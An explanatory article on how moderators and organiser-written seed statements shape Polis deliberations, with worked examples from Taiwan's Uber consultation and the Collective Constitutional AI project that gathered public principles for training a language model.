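# Statement moderation in Polis deliberations about AI behavior

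## How a Polis conversation works and what its moderators can do

Polis is open-source software for finding out what a large group of people think about a question. Participants write short statements in answer to a prompt and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's statements. The software then groups participants by how they voted, and lists the statements that divide the groups and those that all the groups accept. Development began in 2012, and the developer is a nonprofit called the Computational Democracy Project. Users include governments, journalists, political movements and academic researchers, according to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021).

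Since 2023, several organisations have used Polis to ask the public how AI systems should behave. In the best-documented case, the AI company Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public deliberations on technology, and trained a language model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. In these exercises, moderators decide which submitted statements the other participants can vote on. Polis computes its results only from votes, so a statement that no voter sees cannot appear in the results, even if many people would have agreed with it.

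### From submission to the moderator's decision

The organisers of a conversation, whom Polis calls "owners", write a prompt, choose a few settings and usually enter some seed statements so the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and can vote on it but not reply. Anyone who finds a view missing can add it as a statement of fewer than 140 characters, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis*. The project's *FAQ* estimates that roughly ten people vote for every person who writes a statement.

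One of the statements in Anthropic's exercise was "AI should be respectful". When a participant submits a statement like this, it appears in the conversation's admin interface, where the owner can accept it, reject it, or leave it unmoderated, according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation*. The effect of leaving it unmoderated depends on a setting. Under strict moderation, voters see a statement only after a moderator accepts it, so leaving it unmoderated hides it from them just as rejecting it would. Under permissive moderation, the statement is in circulation from the start, and a moderator can remove it later.

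Polis does not tell participants whether moderators accepted or rejected their statements, or why. A participant whose statement never appears cannot tell whether it was rejected or is still waiting for review. The Computational Democracy Project suggests that moderators write a basic rubric, partly so that participants know in advance what to expect.

Moderators also cannot restore a rejected statement. They can copy its text into a seed statement, but the new statement starts without votes and comes from the organisers instead of the participant. They can correct a statement the same way, by rejecting the original and entering an altered version.

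Moderators have wide powers, and the software does little to restrain them. Small and colleagues, several of whom work on Polis, admit that even light moderation can introduce bias and that the platform relies on "benevolent moderators" who try to avoid it. They planned to look into letting participants moderate, but saw a risk that participants would silence each other.

Outsiders can check moderation only afterwards, in the data export, which contains all the statements, including the rejected ones. According to Polis's column guide, the export marks each statement with 1 if a moderator allowed it, −1 if a moderator rejected it and 0 if nobody moderated it. It also gives the text, the author's number and the counts of agree and disagree votes. The guide lists no column for the reason, so anyone who wants to know why a statement was rejected has to infer it from the wording and any rules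 the organisers published. The official export also omits which statements were seeds, according to *Reference Datasets*, the documentation of valency_anndata, a software package for analysing Polis data. That makes it harder to trace a rejected text that came back as a seed.

Besides the statements, the Computational Democracy Project's *Export* lists a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, which a third party can use to recompute the groups. The Project advises owners to publish the whole export when a conversation ends and to tell participants beforehand that they will, but owners can ignore this advice.

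Moderation does not seem to have changed much in recent versions. The Project's 2025 documentation still describes the silent decision, the irreversible rejection and the marking in the export. A newer version, Polis 2.0, was being previewed by 2025, according to mySociety's *Q&A for ‘Tech for deliberation and participation’ TICTeC 2025 session* (2025), and people still removed statements by hand in a study of American opinion run under that name (discussed below). A given installation may behave differently, since Polis is open source and anyone can modify it, as Anthropic and its partner did.

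### Routing

If the moderator accepts "AI should be respectful", it joins a pool that may hold hundreds of statements. Participants vote 20 to 60 times on average, so most will see only part of the pool, and there has to be a way to choose which statements each person sees.

Polis chooses by a lottery with unequal odds, which it calls routing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* gives the considerations in plain language. A statement's odds improve if votes on it help to predict where a participant falls in the range of opinion, if it looks likely to foster consensus, and if it is new. They worsen if many people pass on it, since passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant. (The Project mentions a debate over whether experts' statements suffer unfairly from this, because technical language also makes people pass.)

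Small and colleagues published the arithmetic as it stood in 2021. Polis multiplies four factors and squares the product:

- the estimated share of participants who agree with the statement;
- the estimated share who do not pass on it;
- a factor that grows with the distance an "agree" vote would move someone from the centre of the opinion map;
- a bonus for novelty, which is 9 for a statement without votes, 5 after five votes, 3 after ten, and close to 1 after forty.

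A new statement has no votes, so Polis assumes a value of one half for each of the first two factors. Leaving the map factor aside, its weight is (0.5 × 0.5 × 9)², or about 5.1. An established statement with 80% agreement and 10% passes has a weight of (0.8 × 0.9)², or about 0.5. Polis is therefore about ten times as likely to show the new statement next. This advantage fades within a few dozen votes, after which the statement's weight depends on how people have voted on it.

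Under the published routing formula, both divisiveness and agreement raise a statement's odds of being shown, and those odds approach zero if almost nobody supports it. The *FAQ* describes routing more simply, as a preference for divisive statements over consensus ones, which is only partly correct.

Routing thus does part of the moderator's job by showing gibberish less often once it collects passes. But participants have to vote on it first, and according to The Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any accepted statement may still be shown to any participant at any time. Rejecting a statement prevents this. Routing also doesn't fully even out vote counts. Small and colleagues found that statements submitted early still get more votes than late ones, because early participants don't see later statements unless they come back. A statement that a moderator takes several days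 to review presumably gets fewer votes for the same reason.

### Opinion groups and consensus

Polis calculates its results from the table of votes alone and does not analyse the wording of statements. This is why it worked in Traditional Chinese without adaptation, and why the basic system needs people to spot insults and duplicates.

Polis uses the table to place people who voted alike in the same opinion group, without considering their age, party or occupation. There are usually between two and five groups. Small and colleagues' version of the method leaves out anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.

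In a Polis conversation at a 2026 conference on AI and community care in Oxford, 61 people cast 551 votes on 20 statements. Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) reports three groups, of 17, 21 and 8 people. One statement held that families caring for someone seriously ill should be offered AI tools even if the tools are imperfect. Overall, 49% agreed, but the shares within the groups were 15%, 94% and 0%. Another statement, that government services must always give the public a way to reach a human being, had 97% agreement and no disagreement.

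Group-aware consensus is a score designed to tell such cases apart. Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares together. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is close to 0 if very few people in any one group agree, however popular the statement is in the others. In the Oxford conversation, the group of 8 could lower the score as much as the group of 21 could. The score is meant to prevent a statement from counting as consensus just because a large group outvoted a small one.

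The groups can also be misleading. In the best-known Polis conversation, on whether Taiwan should allow Uber, the software split participants into groups for and against the company. *Sorting a Public*, a study of how users, moderators and the algorithm shaped that debate, found more nuanced positions in the statements, and in the order in which they appeared, than this division suggests.

Polis updates its report continuously, and the owner can open it at any time. A moderator may therefore know how opinion is splitting before ruling on the next statement. Participants can also see a version of the opinion map if the organisers switch it on. MIT Technology Review describes people responding to the map by drafting statements meant to win votes on both sides of a divide. Because the statements people have seen influence what they write next, rejecting a statement early can also affect which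 statements are submitted later.

### The Uber conversation in Taiwan, 2015

The Uber debate was the first test of vTaiwan, a consultation process that grew out of the Sunflower Movement, the mass protests of 2014. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan*, the government asked g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, to build a way of listening to the whole country, and the first conversation opened in August 2015. The organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and advertised on Facebook to attract a wider range of participants.

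Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. About half of these, 98, remained after moderation. Small and colleagues analysed the votes of 1,238 participants, excluding those who cast fewer than seven. The two camps disagreed about whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, but both prioritised safety and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance.

The Uber conversation took place before Polis had routing, so statements appeared in no particular order of usefulness. The Polis team therefore advised moderators to cut statements more aggressively than it does now, a difference that matters when using the Uber record as a model for later exercises. The record is still valuable because its full export is public in *Data exports from "open data" Polis conversations*.

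### Collective Constitutional AI, 2023

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides training. The company's staff had compiled the existing list. For the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project set out to get a list from the public instead. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in detail.

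The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. They also modified Polis so that participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all those available if there were fewer, before writing their own. This reduced duplicates and nonsense. Even so, only 275 of the 1,127 statements participants submitted were left after moderation.

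Moderators removed about three quarters of the statements but a smaller share of the ideas, since many of the rejected statements were duplicates and the moderators reworded others to keep them. Participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which appears to be the number of votes divided by the number of statements.) Spread evenly, those votes come to 139 for each of the 275 remaining statements, compared with 34 if all 1,127 had been kept, so the estimates of agreement within each group rest on more evidence.

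Polis found two opinion groups. Group-aware consensus ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 with a median of 0.70, so most statements had fairly broad support. The team wanted the public constitution to have as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own, which had 95 by its count, mainly to reduce the risk that training would go wrong. Two people independently broke the public's statements down into single ideas and then settled their differences. The team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas, which put the effective threshold at 0.723. Since this is above the median, fewer than half of the 275 statements can have qualified.

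Next, three people merged overlapping statements, again working separately before agreeing on a version. Finally, the team rephrased each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, because the training method requires that form. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics.

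### Taiwan's AI deliberations and later conversations

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) joined the Collective Intelligence Project's programme of alignment assemblies in May 2023. These assemblies are public deliberations on how AI should behave or be governed, and moda's *Alignment Assemblies* describes them as a way for everyone to have a say in the direction of AI. They need not use Polis, but the ministry's first one did. By 1 August 2023, moda reports, 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on 126 statements about generative AI, and Polis had sorted 260 of the participants into three groups. A statement that AI-generated content should cite its sources received 95% agreement. Participants were almost evenly split on whether people can trust the government to use AI in its own work, with 36% agreeing and 35% disagreeing.

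The ministry used the disagreements to choose the topics for two workshops, in Taipei and Tainan, which 95 people attended. Most of them came from an ideas competition called the Ideathon, and more than six in ten worked in digital technology or design, so they were not representative of Taiwan's population. In his speech *Democratizing AI*, Yen-Lin Huang (2023) confirms that the organisers used Polis to collect the views of Ideathon attendees. He also mentions an upgrade to "Polis 2.0", apparently meaning Polis combined with Talk to the City, a separate tool that uses a language model to arrange statements by theme.

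vTaiwan, which volunteers run, took up AI in the same year. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan*, list a 2023 topic on democratic input to AI, along with a basic law on AI and a guideline on generative AI for 2024. The 2023 consultation included a Polis conversation. The list does not name the tools used for the other two, and it would be a mistake to count them as Polis cases on the strength of vTaiwan's history with the software.

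The largest of the recent AI conversations is the American study described in *Polis 2.0*, by Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill. They recruited more than 1,000 people by quota to give their views on AI, and collected 87,317 votes, an average of 77 per person. The organisers entered about 150 seed statements. Participants' statements numbered about 1,000, and human moderators removed another 300. If the 1,000 are those left after moderation, moderators rejected a little under a quarter of what participants wrote, compared with half in the Uber conversation and three quarters in Collective Constitutional AI.

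## The written rules and the choice between approving first and removing later

The organisers of a Polis conversation must decide which reasons justify rejecting a statement and whether voters see statements before or after a moderator checks them.

### Four sets of rules

The Computational Democracy Project's rubric for organisers is mostly about saving voters' time. In a large conversation, a thousand people may each have to pass on the same line of gibberish when they could have voted on a real proposal. The Project therefore advises moderators to reject spam, irrelevant remarks (its example comes from someone on a bus, looking at the sky) and duplicates, though similar statements can both stay if they differ subtly in meaning. It also advises against statements that contain more than one idea, because a vote to agree doesn't show which idea the voter supports.

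The Crowd Wisdom Project, which runs its own Polis site, published a longer policy in July 2023. It bans personal attacks, hate speech, harassment and discrimination, and treats advertising as spam. It also bans misinformation, which is harder to enforce because a moderator has to decide whether a claim is true before anyone votes on it. Other organisers can leave voters to disagree with claims they recognise as false.

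Under the same policy, participants can report other people's statements and appeal against the rejection of their own. The moderation team itself hears the appeal, and its decision is final. Appealing may be hard in practice because Polis does not notify participants of a rejection, so they first have to notice that their statement is missing. Statements are also anonymous, so the moderators cannot confirm that the person appealing wrote the statement.

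Huang and colleagues set the moderation criteria for Collective Constitutional AI in advance, drawing on both documents but not adopting everything in them. The criteria don't ban misinformation, mention appeals, or exclude statements with several ideas. At least one statement with several ideas, which asked AI to be kind, honest and helpful, passed moderation.

vTaiwan had concentrated on how people wrote. On its page for the Uber conversation, *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), it asked participants to begin with 我覺得, which can mean "I feel" or "I think", to put separate feelings in separate statements, and not to ask questions. Each statement was to stand alone and need not answer anyone else's. These instructions make voting easier, since nobody can sensibly agree with a question, and a reply means little to a voter who hasn't seen the original. The opening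 phrase may also make people readier to write. According to *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a facilitator's notes from the field, "I feel" gives people permission to answer from their own sense of things without claiming expertise.

The table compares the four. A dash means that the published rules do not mention the point.

| Point | The Computational Democracy Project | Crowd Wisdom Project | Collective Constitutional AI | vTaiwan's Uber instructions |
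|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam or nonsense | Reject | Reject, including advertising | Reject | — |
| Duplicates | Reject, unless the meaning differs | Reject repetitive posts | Reject | — |
| More than one idea | Reject, then re-enter as separate seeds | — | — | Write each feeling separately |
| Irrelevance | Reject | May remove | Reject | — |
| Abuse | Mentions profanity only in advice on embedding Polis | Reject | Reject | — |
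| Misinformation | — | Reject | — | — |
| Wording | — | — | Reject if unintelligible or badly formatted; reword where possible | Begin with "I feel"; no questions |
| Technical infeasibility | — | — | Reject | — |
| Product capabilities | — | — | Reject | — |
| Appeal | — | Yes, to the moderation team | — | — |

Technical infeasibility and product capabilities are grounds for excluding statements only in the AI exercise. In the project announcement, Huang and colleagues list each as a separate ground. The second covers statements about what a product can do rather than the values it should follow. The later paper gives a shorter list and discusses infeasible statements under irrelevance.

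Both grounds follow from how Anthropic planned to use the results. Constitutional AI trains a model to prefer one answer to another. It can't give a chatbot a live news feed or a way to report crimes, so a principle requiring either would be no use in training. But a statement that AI should report crimes is still an opinion about how AI should behave, and participants could have voted on it. Moderators usually exclude statements, such as spam and duplicates, to save voters' time or make their votes easier to interpret. Here they also excluded statements that didn't fit the organisers' planned use of the results.

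Judging whether a statement is infeasible, like judging whether it is misinformation, also requires the moderator to decide a question of fact. The answer depends on the technology available at the time and on how much of the system the organisers are prepared to change. An organiser who could add tools to the chatbot as well as train it could reasonably have kept some of the statements that Collective Constitutional AI rejected.

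### What the two modes do

Strict moderation works as a whitelist and permissive moderation as a blacklist. In both modes, voters can see accepted statements and can't see rejected ones. The modes differ only on statements that no moderator has ruled on, which strict moderation hides and permissive moderation shows.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined the exports of 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 participants, and the source code behind them. Polis applies the moderation setting, permissive or strict, when a participant arrives, so an organiser could change it partway through a conversation. Switching from permissive to strict would hide every statement still waiting for a decision and exclude the votes on those statements from the calculation of opinion groups.

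In the 112 conversations for which Gelauff tabulates decisions, participants submitted 37,366 statements. Moderators accepted 14,200, rejected 16,926 and made no decision on 6,240, or about one in six. Whether voters could see the undecided statements depended only on the switch.

The Computational Democracy Project describes strict moderation as the default and recommends it particularly to organisers who embed Polis in their own websites, where a participant's profanity would otherwise appear at once. Many organisers evidently choose not to use strict moderation. It was used in 59 of the 115 conversations whose mode was known in Gelauff's main set, and in 95 of 255 in a wider collection that includes smaller conversations.

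### Tang's experience with Uber and Airbnb

Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, moderated vTaiwan's Polis conversations on both Uber and Airbnb. For Uber, Tang used strict moderation and watched the queue almost constantly, approving new statements as quickly as possible. For Airbnb, Tang began with permissive moderation. The number of statements grew rapidly, many were not very good, and Tang had to prune them in a hurry. Polis allowed only one moderator per conversation at the time, so nobody could share the work.

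Looking back in 2018, Tang offered no firm rule for choosing between strict and permissive moderation. Tang thought strict moderation was good if a moderator could watch around the clock, because it doesn't waste anybody's time, but that permissive moderation might be better if the moderator could only check a few times a day. Tang saw the choice mostly as a trade-off between participants' time and moderators' time. Tang also worried less about long lists of statements on heated topics than on mild ones, because people will vote on a great many statements when the topic is heated.

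The comparison is useful because the same person moderated both conversations, but they differed in more than moderation mode. Two days before the Airbnb conversation was due to close, the company emailed all its members in Taiwan, and a huge number of people joined. They would have brought extra statements under either mode. According to Gelauff, Polis also gave every statement an equal chance of being shown until January 2018, so a weak statement in the Airbnb conversation kept appearing as often as a good one until Tang removed it. A permissive conversation might go better today if Polis's routing succeeds in showing weak statements less often.

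Tang's constant attention to the Uber queue also avoided delay, the main drawback of strict moderation. Delay matters because most participants do not come back to vote on statements they missed. In Gelauff's data, the median first session lasted about four minutes, and about 8.5% of participants are known to have returned for a second, though the true rate may be higher because Polis can mistake a returning person for a new one. The largest conversation, held by the German political movement Aufstehen in 2018, had more than 33,000 participants and received 26% of its responses in the first 24 hours. A statement submitted there at the opening but approved a day later would have missed about a quarter of the voting.

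Under permissive moderation the burden falls on voters instead, because some of their votes go to statements that moderators later remove. Gelauff counted 180,944 such votes, only two or three per cent of all votes in the data, but the data cover conversations in both modes and the share is presumably higher in permissive ones. The automatic "agree" that Polis records for a statement's author accounted for 11% of the 180,944.

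An organiser can also reduce the load by closing submissions. The Computational Democracy Project suggests doing this in conversations that run for weeks, once new statements mostly repeat old ones. It also suggests warning participants so that they have time to return and vote on the remaining statements. Tang was less sure, because the people who came from Airbnb's email contributed a lot that was useful with only 48 hours left, and a ban on new statements would have excluded those contributions.

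### Light and strong moderation

The case for light moderation starts from The Computational Democracy Project's claim that Polis will work without any moderation. The software can collect votes and form groups without a moderator, but that does not show that the results are as good. Supporters of light moderation expect voters to deal with poor statements themselves by disagreeing or passing, after which Polis's routing shows those statements to fewer people.

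There is some evidence that voters agree less with the statements that moderators reject. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes from people other than their authors with statements in the same conversations that had the same number of votes. The rejected ones received 9.3 percentage points less agreement. Most of the gap came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher, while disagreement was 2.6 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Passes also lower the odds that routing will show a statement to other voters.

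The gap is fairly small, though, and the sample leaves out the worst statements, because gibberish that a moderator deletes within minutes never gets ten votes. The comparison mostly covers statements plausible enough to stay up for a while, and voters and moderators often seem to have disagreed about those.

Routing can also sharply reduce how often a statement is shown after only a few votes, and no moderator reviews the outcome. Suppose a new statement has the author's automatic "agree" and five passes. The formula then estimates that a quarter of participants agree with it and a quarter do not pass, and its novelty bonus has fallen to about 4.5. Leaving the map factor aside, its weight is (0.25 × 0.25 × 4.5)², or about 0.08. An established statement with 80% agreement and 10% passes has more than six times that weight. Gelauff warns that a few early passes can keep a statement largely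 out of sight for a long time. The five participants may have passed because they found the statement confusing, or because it concerns a minority to which none of them belonged.

Gelauff reports that this filter did not work between March 2025 and July 2026, because a bug made Polis give every statement an equal chance of being shown. Organisers who relied on the standard software to filter weak statements during that period got no help from it, however people voted.

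*Facilitating a Polis Conversation* gives a different reason for restraint, which is that too much moderation can make a conversation sterile. A little off-topic content keeps people's minds fresh, and if everything is strictly on topic, participants may feel that they are reading a policy document. This is one facilitator's experience, and Gelauff's figures don't test it.

Another facilitator, who runs national-scale conversations, argues for "strong" moderation and rejects the common advice to let the system handle the noise in large conversations, because it doesn't protect people who join later. They may see a run of careless or repetitive statements and give up before reaching anything worthwhile. *Polis Discussion*, a set of Japanese notes on debates among Polis users, reports the same concern about later participants from the thread "Improving the moderation workflow in large conversations".

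The facilitator's evidence is that many participants said they were bored by judging random "tweets" and found even good statements tiring to assess when they were not part of a narrative. The first complaint is a reason to remove poor statements, but the second is about Polis itself, because the statements left would still be unconnected even if a moderator rejected half of them.

The claim that poor statements put off later participants is plausible, but it still rests on facilitators' experience. Gelauff's data offer only indirect evidence. Gelauff separates conversations in which participants typically voted on most of the available statements from open-ended ones in which they saw only a fraction. The median participant cast 27 votes in the first session of an open-ended conversation and 33 in the other kind. That might mean that people make more effort when they can see the end of the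 list, but they spent the same time in both, 226 seconds, and were about equally likely to return (8.3% in open-ended conversations and 8.4% in the others). Across all the conversations, those with 10% more statements had about 2% more votes per person, which doesn't suggest that long lists drive people away. None of this measures the quality of the statements, and Gelauff cautions that the data cannot establish cause, because organisers were not randomly assigned to either approach.

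Strong moderation also takes a lot of work. The national-scale facilitator's team had reached the limit of what it could do by hand. Users in *Polis Discussion* complain that the moderation screen listed only the newest 100 statements, with no way to page back to the rest. A statement that slips off the screen stays hidden from voters under strict moderation, perhaps for good, but stays in circulation under permissive moderation, however bad it is.

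The same notes describe a possible compromise. A panel of ten or twenty people who don't mind voting would see new statements first, and the system would drop any whose pattern of votes added little to what existing statements had already revealed. Everyone else would see only the statements that remained. This would save moderators work, but the panel would have to include people from each opinion group. Otherwise the system could drop a statement that seemed uninformative from the panel's votes but would have divided the wider public.

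### Which mode the AI deliberations used

Neither the Collective Constitutional AI paper by Huang and colleagues nor the project's announcement says whether participants could vote on a statement before a moderator accepted it.

The design only hints at whether moderators approved statements first or removed them later. The organisers required 30 votes before anyone could write a statement and told participants they could finish after 40, but had entered only 21 seed statements. Under strict moderation, the first participants would have run out of statements to vote on until the moderators approved about 20 more, which would have given the moderators a good reason to work quickly. Under permissive moderation, new statements would have appeared automatically, but early participants would have seen whatever the others had typed.

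Totals from other exercises also don't show whether moderators approved statements first or removed them later. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a project on AI governance by Chatham House, vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, funded by OpenAI. The project recruited 528 people internationally, 327 in a youth group and 212 in Taiwan, and used Polis to find out which questions they thought most urgent. Of the 389 statements in the global agenda-setting exercise, 307 had at least 70% agreement, which could have happened under either mode.

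The votes on rejected statements would be more informative. If many of them have votes from people other than their authors, voters must have seen them before a moderator rejected them, which suggests permissive moderation. If almost none do, the organisers probably approved statements first. Huang and colleagues have published their data from before and after processing, so this check may be possible for Collective Constitutional AI.

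## Seed statements written by the organisers

Organisers shape a Polis conversation by writing statements as well as by rejecting them. All but one of the 119 conversations that Gelauff studied opened with seed statements, and half had between 16 and 32. In the median conversation, these opening seeds made up 17.6% of all statements by the end. In 61% of the conversations, organisers also added seeds after voting had begun, typically about nine.

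Seeds give the first participants something to vote on and show them that a statement should be short, self-contained and possible to agree or disagree with. They can also show voters the known arguments. Audrey Tang, who moderated the Uber conversation, compares them to the handbook that people receive at the start of a face-to-face deliberation, which lists the parties' main positions.

*Facilitating a Polis Conversation* advises organisers who want informal or silly statements to seed a few, because people take seeds as a guide to what they are allowed to say. But it differs on how much seeds should cover, and suggests often leaving obvious gaps in the arguments. According to the notes, people who submit one statement tend to submit more, and a gap may provoke someone to start. The risk is that nobody fills the gap. Only 15.8% of participants in Gelauff's data wrote a statement, so most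 people can register a view only if somebody else has put it into words.

### vTaiwan's nine seeds

In a 2018 interview published on archive.tw, Tang said vTaiwan "more or less" followed a formula of nine seeds. Three are about the voter, such as whether they have used Uber. Three state positions, such as that insurance is important, and three express wishes, such as that the government would do more to rein in Uber. The organisers found the positions and wishes by asking stakeholders what they would put in if they could choose only one thing. They also turned lobbyists' demands into seeds, hoping that the conversation would refine these polarised positions.

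The Uber list follows the formula loosely. *Sorting a Public* gives ten statements, which the moderator entered in under nine minutes on 30 June 2015, two weeks before official voting began. Three were about the voter: "I have used Uber", "I am a taxi driver" and "I am an Uber driver". The other seven were about policy:

- Uber can charge more at peak times.
- Drivers should be able to work for several companies.
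- The transport ministry should crack down on unlicensed taxis.
- Uber cars should be clearly marked.
- Uber drivers should have insurance.
- Uber should pay tax where it operates.
- Uber should report how it settles disputes to the ministry.

The moderator later rejected the two statements about being a driver, but the reason is not in the record. Polis ignores votes on rejected statements when it forms opinion groups, so people's answers about their occupation no longer affected the groups directly. Organisers can now get the same result by marking such statements as "meta-statements", which help to interpret the groups but are not used to form them. Polis gives each meta-statement a fixed routing weight of 49, nearly ten times that of an ordinary new statement, so most people see them early.

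After a participant argued that Uber was an IT platform, the moderator entered another seed with the opposing view, that Uber belonged to the service industry because it employed drivers. On 15 July, the first official day of voting, the moderator entered four criticisms of Uber within 18 seconds. The early seeds therefore leaned towards regulation, but they evidently did not decide which side attracted more people, since the group more favourable to Uber appeared to be larger by the end. However, the moderator also later entered statements favourable to Uber.

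Looking back, Tang thought that only one of the original seeds, the one on accident insurance, had reached the final consensus list. Tang saw this as the reason to use Polis rather than send out a survey. One in seven is a fairer figure than one in ten, because statements like "I am a taxi driver" could never have become points of consensus. Some of the remaining seven also came from people who wanted opposite things.

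The insurance seed may also have benefited from coming first. On 2 July the moderator had added a second insurance statement, about cover for passengers. Two weeks later a participant wrote that every Uber driver should take out insurance for passengers, and the moderator rejected it. It was probably rejected as a duplicate, since Tang tended to reject statements that repeated an earlier point. If so, a participant who independently had the same idea as the organisers could only vote on the organisers' version.

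### The 21 seeds of Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues wrote 21 seeds for the American exercise. They based seven directly on Anthropic's existing constitution and wrote others to bring in a range of perspectives. To check the balance, they tagged 11 seeds as promoting a behaviour and nine as warning against one. The remaining seed, on respect for non-Western perspectives, has neither tag. They also tagged eight of the 21 as potentially controversial, including a pair that take opposite sides on whether the common good should come before individual liberty.

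The team had run pilots without seed statements, in which participants were often confused and proposed statements outside the scope of the exercise. The paper doesn't report how many people took part or what they wrote. The team also had data problems in pilots that admitted people unfamiliar with generative AI. If these were the same pilots, that unfamiliarity may explain some of the confusion.

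The paper's appendices contain the seeds, the similar statements that the team merged and the 75 principles of the public constitution. The table below matches them by wording, because the paper does not report what happened to each seed. "Seed alone" means that the appendices show no participant's statement merged into the principle.

| Seed, shortened | Team's tags | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Be as helpful as possible | — | Principle 31, merged with one similar statement |
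| Balance both sides of political issues | — | No direct match; principle 23 is similar but comes from participants |
| Say nothing racist or sexist | — | Principle 60, merged with two |
| Don't be threatening or aggressive | From Anthropic's constitution | Principle 20, seed alone |
| Cause no harm to anyone | — | Principle 57, merged with one |
| Act on universal human equality | From Anthropic's constitution | Principle 65, merged with one |
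| Respect human rights | From Anthropic's constitution | Principle 40, seed alone |
| Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | From Anthropic's constitution | Principle 25, seed alone |
| Don't pose as a professional adviser | — | No match |
| Don't act as if you have a human identity | — | No direct match; principle 54 is related but comes from participants |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | From Anthropic's constitution; controversial | No direct match; principle 43 covers the subject in other words |
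| Obey the user | — | No match |
| Don't threaten humanity | From Anthropic's constitution | Principle 24, merged with one |
| Give information only when very confident of it | — | Principle 68, seed alone |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | From Anthropic's constitution; controversial | No match |
| Prioritise marginalised communities | Controversial | No match |
| Rectify historical injustices | Controversial | No match |
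| Protect free speech, even if offensive | Controversial | No match |
| Put the common good before individual rights | Controversial | Left out because the opinion groups disagreed |
| Put individual liberty before collective welfare | Controversial | Left out because the opinion groups disagreed |
| Support democracy | Controversial | No match |

At least nine of the 21 seeds reached the public constitution, seven of them among its first 60 principles. None of the eight controversial seeds reached the constitution.

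The team merged five of the nine seeds with similar statements from participants. It merged only statements that had already been selected for their high consensus scores, so the participants' statements would probably have produced similar principles without the seeds. The wording would have been different, however. For example, the principle against racism and sexism combines a seed with two participants' statements, and only the seed mentions sexism.

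The other four principles may depend on the seeds, but participants could have had the same ideas without them. Moderators rejected duplicates in this exercise too, so they may have rejected a participant's statement that AI should not be aggressive because it duplicated the seed. The published data include the rejected statements, so a researcher could look for such cases.

### Whether the seeds made a material difference

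Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have materially affected the final output. They argued that there were 275 statements after moderation and that only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds.

The seeds were indeed a small share of the pool, at 21 of 275 statements, or less than 8%. But a seed is a visible source for nine of the 75 principles, or 12%, and the only visible source for four of those nine. Whether that matters depends on what the result is for. It would hardly change a general account of what Americans want from a chatbot, but each principle was also an instruction for training a model.

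The claim about early voters is weaker. A seed soon loses its novelty bonus, but a popular seed keeps an advantage because routing also favours statements with more agreement. Under the published formula, an established statement with 80% agreement is about two and a half times as likely to appear next as one with 50%, if 10% of voters pass on each and other things are equal. Polis also has a setting that shows seeds to every participant first. Huang and colleagues do not mention using it, but the vote counts in their data should show whether they did.

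Extra votes can help a popular statement qualify as consensus, even if the share of voters who agree stays the same. When Polis estimates agreement for routing, it adds two imaginary votes, one of them an "agree", which pulls the estimate towards one half when there are few real votes. Suppose it treats the groups' votes in the same way when it calculates consensus. If 9 out of 10 voters in each of the two groups agree with a statement, it scores (10/12)², or 0.69, and misses the threshold of 0.723. If 90 out of 100 voters in each group agree, it scores (91/102)², or 0.80, and qualifies. A seed that has been collecting votes from the start is likely to have more of them than a statement submitted near the end.

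The argument also leaves out the effect of seeds on what participants wrote. In its announcement, Anthropic described people as voting on "existing rules" or adding their own. For the earliest participants, those rules were mostly seeds, and these participants had to vote on up to 30 statements before they could write one. The team's pilots suggest that reading seeds changes what people submit. It may change only the form and scope of their statements, as intended, but the paper gives no evidence that the effect was limited to that.

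### The overlap with Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* reports an overlap of roughly 50% in concepts and values between the public's principles and the company's. Its first example of a similar principle, on human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment, came from a seed statement drawn from Anthropic's constitution.

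Five of the seven seeds based on the company's constitution reached the public constitution. The principle against threatening or aggressive responses has identical wording in both. The seeds therefore probably raised the overlap. This is an inference, because neither Anthropic nor Huang and colleagues report the figure without the seeds.

The direct effect was probably small. If the 50% refers to principles, about 37 or 38 of the 75 overlapped. Removing the three that came from Anthropic's constitution and rest only on a seed would lower the overlap to about 48%, and removing all five would lower it to about 46%. These figures would change somewhat if the team counted ideas instead of principles, or if other statements replaced the ones removed. Most of the overlap must still have come from elsewhere. Many participants wanted what Anthropic already wanted, such as honesty and the avoidance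 of harm.

The seeds matter more for the claim that the public's principles were largely "self-generated". Huang and colleagues name only one exception, a principle inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. But the public also approved principles on equality, human rights and torture that came from seeds based on Anthropic's list, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

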